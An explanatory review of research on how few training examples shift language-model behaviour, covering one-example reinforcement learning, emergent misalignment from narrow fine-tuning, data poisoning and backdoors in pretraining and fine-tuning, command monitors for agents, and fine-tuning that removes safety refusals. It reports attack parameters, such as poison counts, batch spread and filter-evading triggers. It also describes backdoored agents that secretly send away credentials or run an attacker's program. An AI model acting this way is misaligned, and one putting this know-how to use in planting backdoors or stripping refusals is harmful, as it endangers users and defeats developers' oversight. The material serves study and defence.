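When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker. They also trained a model on two texts with different themes at the same time, and each text caused as much priming as it did alone.

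### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy Sun and colleagues tried was to expand the text with intermediate descriptions that make the keyword less surprising. For example, a passage might mention a bright red, then a red with some orange in it, before naming vermilion. They tested this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simply rewording the text or adding its logical consequences reduced priming less.

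The other remedy is to discard the largest weight changes from the update. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% in PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact and its predictions of Wikipedia text got no worse. Discarding 4% had only a mild effect. They had first kept only the largest 15% of changes, which preserved both memorisation and priming, and they found this remedy by accident when they tried keeping the smaller ones instead. The smaller changes were evidently enough to store the text, and most of the priming came from the largest.

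These percentages apply to the score, which is a ratio, so a 75% cut reduces a 100-fold rise in the keyword's probability to a 25-fold rise.

### One training example, two million attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, rather than on supplied text as in the experiments so far. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The update then makes answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

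In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

One example here was very far from one exposure. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem. In every round, the model wrote eight answers to each copy, 1,024 in all, and then updated its weights eight times. For a problem about the wind on a sail, the results were:

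| Round | Answers written to the one problem so far | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 53.8% |
| 60 | 61,000 | 69.8% |
| 500 | 512,000 | 70.4% |
| 1,860 | 1.9 million | 74.0% |

The answers also differed, so the model trained on a wide variety of text even though the question never changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one problem takes no less computing and may take more.

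Most of the gain came within 60 rounds. The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before round 100, but its test score kept rising slowly. If every answer in a group is correct, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues had added a term to the loss that rewards varied output, so the model still made occasional mistakes it could learn from. By round 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to the test problems remained normal.

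### What the one problem contributed

Before training, the model reached the correct answer to the sail problem, 12.7, in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The answer key listed 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but the error made little difference.

Much of the improvement came from better presentation. The test program looks for the final answer in a marked box, and the untrained model often left the box out or repeated itself until it ran out of space. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any readable final answer, correct or not, training on the sail problem still raised its score to 65.4%. That gain was about four-fifths of the gain in the matching run that rewarded correct answers. When another model judged the answers without regard to the box, the rise was almost the same, from 35.8% to 74.6%, so the trained model was also completing more solutions.

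Showing the model the solved sail problem in its prompt raised its score from 36.0% to 59.0%. A version with 7 billion weights went from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached with reinforcement learning. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so these models already had most of the ability that the training brought out.

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests outside mathematics. On 500 science questions, a program that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 percentage points from reinforcement learning. A model can show such a gain by giving the same answers in a different format. Wang and colleagues also reported gains on science questions after training on one mathematics problem, but only of a few points.

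### Where one example fails

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on one example also works for other models and tasks. They trained two general models for 300 rounds on either one problem or a full set. They used mathematics problems for the mathematics test and logic puzzles for the other tests. "Operation" is a set of puzzles with invented arithmetic symbols, and SynLogic covers 35 types of logic puzzle.

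| Model and test | Before training | One selected example | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Wu and colleagues argue that one example helps only if the model can already solve many of the problems given several attempts. Problems chosen at random often worked about as well as the selected one, which fits the idea that the model learns little from the particular problem.

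Some researchers had suggested instead that Qwen models do well because their training data contained the test questions. There is evidence of this for MATH500, where Qwen, given the first 60% of a question, completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles this way, and one example still helped both models on those puzzles. Contamination may therefore have inflated the mathematics results, but it can't be the whole explanation.

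The SynLogic failure is less conclusive than it looks, because Qwen never solved the selected puzzle in its initial attempts, so training had no correct answers to reinforce. Wu and colleagues then tried two easier puzzles. Qwen initially solved one in 5 of 16 attempts and the other in 1 of 16. It soon mastered both and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

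A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked out and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

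*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse harmful requests also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, which means the change isn't just a model losing its training to refuse.

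In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with 5,400 examples, each seen once, over 43 training steps. They compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of 12 open models did so in both of their runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

Misalignment also appeared late. At step 8, after about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1, the most strongly affected model, had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding habit but was still no worse than its twin. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a more gradual pattern, in which misalignment usually grew as the loss on the training data fell. Both findings can be true, because a model's loss may keep falling after it has mostly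 learned a task.

### The smallest sufficient dose

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of different training examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice for one epoch, in batches of 16. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate.

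Training for a single epoch on 1 per cent of the advice, or 59 examples, had little effect. This may be partly because the run would have lasted only four steps, and the learning rate took ten to reach its peak. Paulo and colleagues also repeated small sets until there had been as many updates as in the full run, so the model saw each example in a set of 59 about 100 times. The most influential 59 then produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 59 produced hardly any.

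The researchers ranked the examples by how closely each one's gradient matched that of misaligned answers. The most influential advice was often confidently and plainly wrong. One answer told a marketing specialist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. The least influential advice was milder, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. But neither wrongness nor confidence predicted an example's influence well, and the most influential examples differed between models.

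Many of the test questions also ask for advice, for instance on a kitchen fire or a possible overdose, and misaligned answers were most common on those questions. Bad advice about fires is closer to the bad career advice used in training than praise for dictators is to insecure code. The 295-example result therefore doesn't show that 295 examples of insecure code would be enough to cause misaligned answers.

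Other datasets needed more examples or had a narrower effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on sequences written by a misaligned teacher model. In training sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned examples did not pass on the misalignment, and 750 to 3,000 passed it on weakly and only in some runs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on recipes, of which 10 to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. These models gave misaligned answers to questions involving fish or the sea but not to general questions, so an evaluation with only general questions would have missed the change.

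Nadaf found that the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one.

### Selecting a behaviour or teaching a new one

A general explanation, suggested by Wu and colleagues' results, is that a few examples are enough to select a behaviour the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes many more. In reinforcement learning, this follows partly from the method. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 40% chance of containing a correct solution to reinforce. That chance falls to 0.08% if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

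The best evidence that training can bring out an ability the model already has comes from deliberately incorrect rewards, which can't teach it how to solve a problem. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on the full sets with such rewards, its score still rose from 40.8 to 57.0 on MATH500 and from 27.2 to 60.8 on Operation, so the rewards must have brought out something it could already do. On SynLogic, where Qwen had almost no ability to bring out, its score fell to zero.

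Nadaf looked for a similar explanation of emergent misalignment inside a model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful training, the model read identical answers after an instruction that described their author as either reckless or cautious. The two descriptions produced different internal activity, and the pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this pattern from its activity, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

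This is good evidence that fine-tuning can draw on a tendency the model already has. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the misalignment may have disappeared because it had learned so little. Also, in Nadaf's own tests with code, models trained on the educational version gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the insecure version, the reverse of the original finding.

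Other results count against a single ready-made persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified a direction in one model's internal activity associated with misalignment from insecure code. Removing that direction from a version of that model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Switching the same content between a coding task and a request for advice also sharply changed the rate of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but mostly because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists explanations based on personas, the intent the data implies, and the training process, and concludes that the question remains open.

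It is also unclear how often larger datasets teach something new. Full training raised Qwen's SynLogic score from 1.5 to 42.6. The model may have learned a new skill, or training may have strengthened methods it already used, but rarely. One way to check is to count the problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) did this for a model with 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a single attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls this result decisive, but the test had only 30 problems, so the drop is one problem.

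A model's starting score also doesn't reliably predict whether one example will help. Before training, Qwen scored higher on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, than on MATH500. Training on one logic puzzle lowered its BBH score from 45.2 to 39.9.

The explanation fails for single facts and associations, which a model can learn from a few exposures even if they are new to it. Orhan's best models recited lists of random words after three exposures, and in Sun and colleagues' models, the least expected words spread the most. The explanation works better for skills that have to apply across many different problems. Training on one logic puzzle improved Qwen's performance on puzzles of the same type, but only the full training set improved its performance across the 35 types in SynLogic.

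## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour

Anyone who can post text on the web may be able to get poisoned documents into a developer's pretraining data and so plant a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a trigger. How serious this threat is depends on how many documents an attacker needs and whether that number grows with the size of the training set.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

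Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, expressed the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards: writing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and favouring one product or false claim over another. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

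Measuring poison as a percentage of the training data makes sense if the attacker controls some part of the web. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the edits to appear in its published copies. But if an attack needs a fixed percentage, the attacker must plant more documents as the training set grows. For Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. Large models would then be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text.

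These experiments could not test that implication because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Each percentage therefore corresponded to a fixed amount of poisoned text, such as 1 million tokens at 0.001%.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the amount of clean text. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and used three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

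The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

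The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

For the smallest model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, but the outcome was the same. The backdoors also started working after a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

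Training on 250 poisoned documents exposes the model 250 times to the association between trigger and gibberish, but only once to each document's text. A poisoned document appeared about once every 48 million tokens in the smallest standard run and about once every billion tokens in the largest.

### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German. They resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point, and varied the share of poisoned sequences between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, regardless of their share.

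Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the other training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They also planted the German switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

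The amount of clean data did have a small effect in fine-tuning. For the GPT-3.5 runs, the researchers fitted this curve, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

On this curve, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about 17%. The constants are rounded, which makes the absolute numbers unreliable but barely affects that ratio. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. Their curve for the Pythia runs did not depend on dataset size.

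### Why separate training steps matter

The number of poisoned texts needed depends on how they are distributed across training batches. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned sequences into each poisoned batch, the Pythia model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the poisoned data.

In the most concentrated version, whole batches were poisoned. The attack was strong after four batches of 1,024 sequences each, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences. In the gibberish runs, 250 documents scattered over the whole of training were enough. The behaviours, models and learning rates differed, so the comparison is rough, but the mechanics of training would also suggest that fewer documents are needed when they are scattered. All the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights, so none of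 them reflects the changes the other examples produce. AdamW also limits how far the weights move in one step, however closely the gradients agree. Poisoned documents scattered through a web corpus would mostly fall in different batches, so the number of documents would be close to the number of training steps that contain one.

Souly and colleagues also used the whole-batch runs to test whether clean text seen *before* the poison makes a difference. They started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, using the same low learning rate, and four batches were enough at all three.

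### Counts for other backdoors

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to misclassify any input that reached a certain length. The trigger is the length, so the text can look ordinary.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent ran the command the user wanted and a second one that sent away the user's credentials. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples independently across 161 fine-tuning runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

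Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced that command at least once in 32 attempts.

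| Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | Failed | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every size | Souly and colleagues |
| Answering in German | Fine-tuning | 50–90 | Over 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 100 | 96% success in one tested model | Souly and colleagues |
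| Wrong classification of long inputs | Fine-tuning | 90 | Reliable | Wen and colleagues |
| Hidden second command | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Never installed | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Hidden second command | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Often installed | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | 250 | 0% after later training | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | 2,500 | 0–1.4% | Hu and colleagues |
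| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | 50,000 | 0.6–20.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 2.1–92.7% | Hu and colleagues |

The units differ between rows. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two epochs, so 750 examples meant 1,500 exposures, and with batches of 32, many of these fell in the same training step. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held roughly as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. Allowing 32 attempts also raises the scores. The 92.7% in the last row drops to 50.9% with a single attempt.

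In the hidden-command runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the data. Backdoors failed to install with 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Of the runs with 25–35% poisoned data, 22 of 48 succeeded, compared with only 6 of 17 at 35–45%. However, every run lasted two epochs, so adding benign examples also added training steps, which might have partly offset any weakening from the extra clean data.

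Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical. A threshold of this kind describes where success becomes common, and individual models may change before or after it.

### What sets the number

The learning rate has a large effect on how many poisoned examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In the toy case of a token whose odds rise with each exposure, the number would have risen about sixteenfold. The timing of the poisoned examples also matters, because the learning rate can change during training. In Llama runs where the rate fell steadily towards zero, poisoned examples at the end of training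 had little effect.

Some behaviours are also easier to produce than others. Almost any random string counts as gibberish, but every token of a command has to be right. Some triggers are harder to learn, too. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent had to tell one year from several others in otherwise identical conversations, while a rare string stands out from the surrounding text. This may explain part of the gap between 50 and 1,000 examples, but no experiment has varied the trigger and the behaviour separately across these set-ups.

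Model size can matter even when the data stay the same. With about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues measured final success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The trigger was an everyday kind of file path that the user's own request would contain. When the trigger was instead a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

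The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. Changing the form of the poisoned text, but not its volume, cut the success rate on the largest model from 92.7% to 3.2%. A document count therefore applies only to one behaviour taught in one way, and fewer documents than the smallest number that has worked so far may be enough.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Clean training weakens backdoors, but often slowly. Souly and colleagues gave a Pythia model five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then finished the run on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Chang and colleagues also found for invented facts. In other runs, the backdoors all reached nearly 100% success but faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned sequences had been spread out. The researchers drew no rule from this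 because they had tested only three such arrangements.

Enough fine-tuning on clean examples can remove a backdoor. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

Training on examples that oppose the planted behaviour weakens it much faster. After planting the German switch in GPT-3.5, Souly and colleagues trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30%. In the Pythia model, 2,000 brought it almost to zero.

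Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived later training because it taught the model to use commands in general but not to refuse the planted command. In the 4-billion-weight model with the everyday trigger, the backdoor's success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, which taught the model the conversation format in which it would run commands. It was 91.3% after further training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

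The same idea would explain why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor disappeared, since safety training teaches refusal directly. But it can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models.

### Why more clean text does not dilute the effect

These results seem to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found in Hubble, where the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a larger training set. The number of copies partly explains the difference. Hubble still recognised texts with 256 copies almost perfectly after 500 billion tokens of training, so a recognition test at 250 exposures would also have shown little dilution. But 250 documents was not so far above the threshold for the gibberish backdoor, since 100 had failed to plant it.

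Larger models also learn more from each exposure, which could cancel the effect of their extra clean text, but this can't be the full explanation either. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text fourfold for models of the same size, and a hundredfold in fine-tuning, and saw little effect.

This is unusual given Chang and colleagues' forgetting curve. Suppose every poisoned document adds the same gain in log probability, each gain fades along that curve, and a training step covers 4 million tokens. In the smallest standard run, a document would arrive every 12 steps, and after 250 documents the total would be roughly 85 times the gain from one. In the largest run, a document would arrive every 250 steps, and the total would stop growing after about 100 documents, at roughly 11 times the gain from one. Yet in the actual run, 250 documents worked and 100 did not. Either backdoors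 fade more slowly than invented facts, or the curve does not apply to these models.

An obvious reason for slower fading is that clean text rarely contains the trigger. By the first-order formula, a clean document weakens the association only if its gradient points against it, and a document without the trigger may barely affect what the model writes after the trigger. The hidden-command runs fit this account. Benign data taught the model not to use the command on untriggered requests, but didn't stop it from learning to use the command after the trigger. When benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoors that installed fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

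However, rarity alone is not enough to protect an association. The German questions with English answers quickly removed a backdoor by opposing the behaviour, without showing the model the trigger. Ordinary clean training also weakened backdoors eventually. An invented biography in Hubble contained details that were rare elsewhere, but memory of it still faded.

The more plausible explanation is that the association is simple and clean text seldom opposes either half of it. A model only has to learn to switch its behaviour when the trigger appears, and every poisoned document trains that switch. Reciting a passage is more fragile, because small disturbances from other text can spoil it at any position. A direct test would plant the same behaviour with triggers that are rare or common in the clean text, and then vary the amount of clean text. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers, but their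 comparison doesn't settle the question because the user's requests also differed. The everyday trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded program is less out of place.

Planting a belief with no trigger would be another useful test, because clean text about the same subject would directly contradict it. Zhang and colleagues showed that such beliefs can persist when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, but they did not vary the amount of clean text. The evidence that planting takes a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents comes from triggered behaviours, and there is no good reason yet to extend it to beliefs in general.

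Nor does it necessarily extend to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text rises above that of a matched clean model. They found approximately

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted constants. In a simple, smooth theory, a would be 2. Poisoning would shift the weights in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift costs only the square of its size. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Each comparison held the total number of tokens roughly constant, so the share and the amount of poisoned text rose together. The experiments therefore don't show directly that share is what counts, although the theory treats it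 that way.

### How far the 250-document result reaches

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. They trained their models on 10 to 40 tokens per weight, while the version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights trained on about 850. In that Olmo 3 run, 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.000007% of the tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant in training sets of up to 260 billion tokens, which is good evidence that it isn't a fixed percentage of the training data. But the number could still rise slowly as training sets grow another 20-fold or more.

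Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when trained on the same data. But with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while one with 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. These were single runs, and 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000 in the larger model, so chance may explain much of the difference. Even with 500,000 documents, three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

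Souly and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor only up to the end of pretraining, and did not show that it would survive realistic later training. They leave open whether complex behaviours need more data. Hu and colleagues' results of zero at 250 documents suggest that at least some do. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) found no public report by August 2026 of anyone triggering a hidden implant in deployed agents to cause widespread destruction. Matsuoka also warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence about any particular released model.

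Even at the highest learning rate tested, GPT-3.5 needed about 20 poisoned examples, each seen once, to pick up the behaviour. In the main pretraining experiment, 100 exposures were too few. These experiments therefore do not show that one or two documents can plant a behaviour.

### Filtering and other defences

When the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays fixed, filtering gets harder as training sets grow, because the same few hundred documents are hidden among more clean ones. The filter also has to catch a larger share if the attacker plants more. To leave only 100 poisoned documents, the number that failed to plant the behaviour, it would have to remove 60% of 250 or 99% of 10,000. Filters that look for strange strings would miss a trigger based on length or on ordinary file paths.

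Not every page an attacker can edit ends up in a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted content gets through web crawling and a developer's data selection. They studied public discussion areas on websites and concluded that planted content could enter pretraining data this way. Such estimates are needed to judge realistically how much effort an attacker would need to get a given number of poisoned documents into a training set. Developers can also prefer sources whose origin they know, but they would then use less of the web.

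Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on general tests, and standard safety benchmarks did not distinguish Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents from benign ones. A more targeted method is to sample answers with much more randomness than usual. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents ran the hidden command on 2–4% of requests without the trigger, while agents trained only on benign examples never did so in 12,000 attempts. Developers can also look for a backdoor by comparing the model with a clean version.

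For agents, the most direct defence is to check each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents never mentioned the hidden command in their replies under normal settings, so a user who read only the replies would have missed it. A small classifier that checked the commands caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. When a second model reviewed the most serious warnings in the context of the conversation, false alarms fell to 1.73% and detection stayed at 100%. All the malicious commands were the same, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other attacks. Limiting an agent's permissions helps even when detection fails. Matsuoka notes that an agent without permission to change protected data can't delete it, whatever it learned in training.

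## How few examples weaken or restore safety training

Developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo that training. Unlike a backdoor, this damage affects refusals in general, so an ordinary test can detect it.

### From examples to exposures

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on 10 to 100 openly harmful examples. After training on just ten examples, Llama 2 complied fully with half of 330 harmful test requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with most of them. Each run lasted five epochs, so the models were shown each example five times, for a total of 50 to 500 exposures.

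Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. After one epoch on Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions with answers, GPT-3.5's harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. This rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a judge that is usually another model.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used much smaller harmless sets. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 8 and 7 billion weights, on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. In the runs that changed all the weights, this came to 500 exposures in 25 training steps. Some of the models had first received extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The table gives harmful-answer rates in per cent:

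| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

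Safety training also used its 10,000 examples for five epochs, or 50,000 exposures, and 500 exposures to harmless text undid most of the effect. But with LoRA, which trains only a small added set of weights, 100 examples did far less damage.

Training on harmless data does not always weaken refusals. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 on 5,000 examples of sorting news articles by topic. The model's harmful-answer rate rose from 7% to 8% on one benchmark and fell slightly on two others.

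Examples that happen to push against refusal make fine-tuning on a harmless set more damaging, but a model can lose its refusals without them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Its harmful-answer rate still reached 53% with one selection method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for random examples.

### Refusals decided in the first few words

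*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, so that the answer begins with a refusal. Making a model without safety training more likely to begin this way made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. This may explain why a few examples can weaken safety training, since fine-tuning would only need to make a different opening more probable to remove the refusal.

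*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this shallowness to a model's tendency to continue consistently with what it has already written. This fits the formula for a training step. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model with little safety training can predict the rest of the refusal, so most of the gradient comes from the opening words.

Wang and colleagues looked for the tokens involved by comparing the probabilities that the base and safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 gave to every token in answers to harmful questions. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut its harmful-answer rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. However, a model pushed this hard towards 50 tokens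 may write little that is useful, which the harmful-answer rate doesn't measure. Blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the rate only to 41.5%.

Guo and colleagues' repair test is better evidence that fine-tuning leaves the ability to refuse in place. They made the Llama models that had lost their refusals start each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The harmful-answer rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

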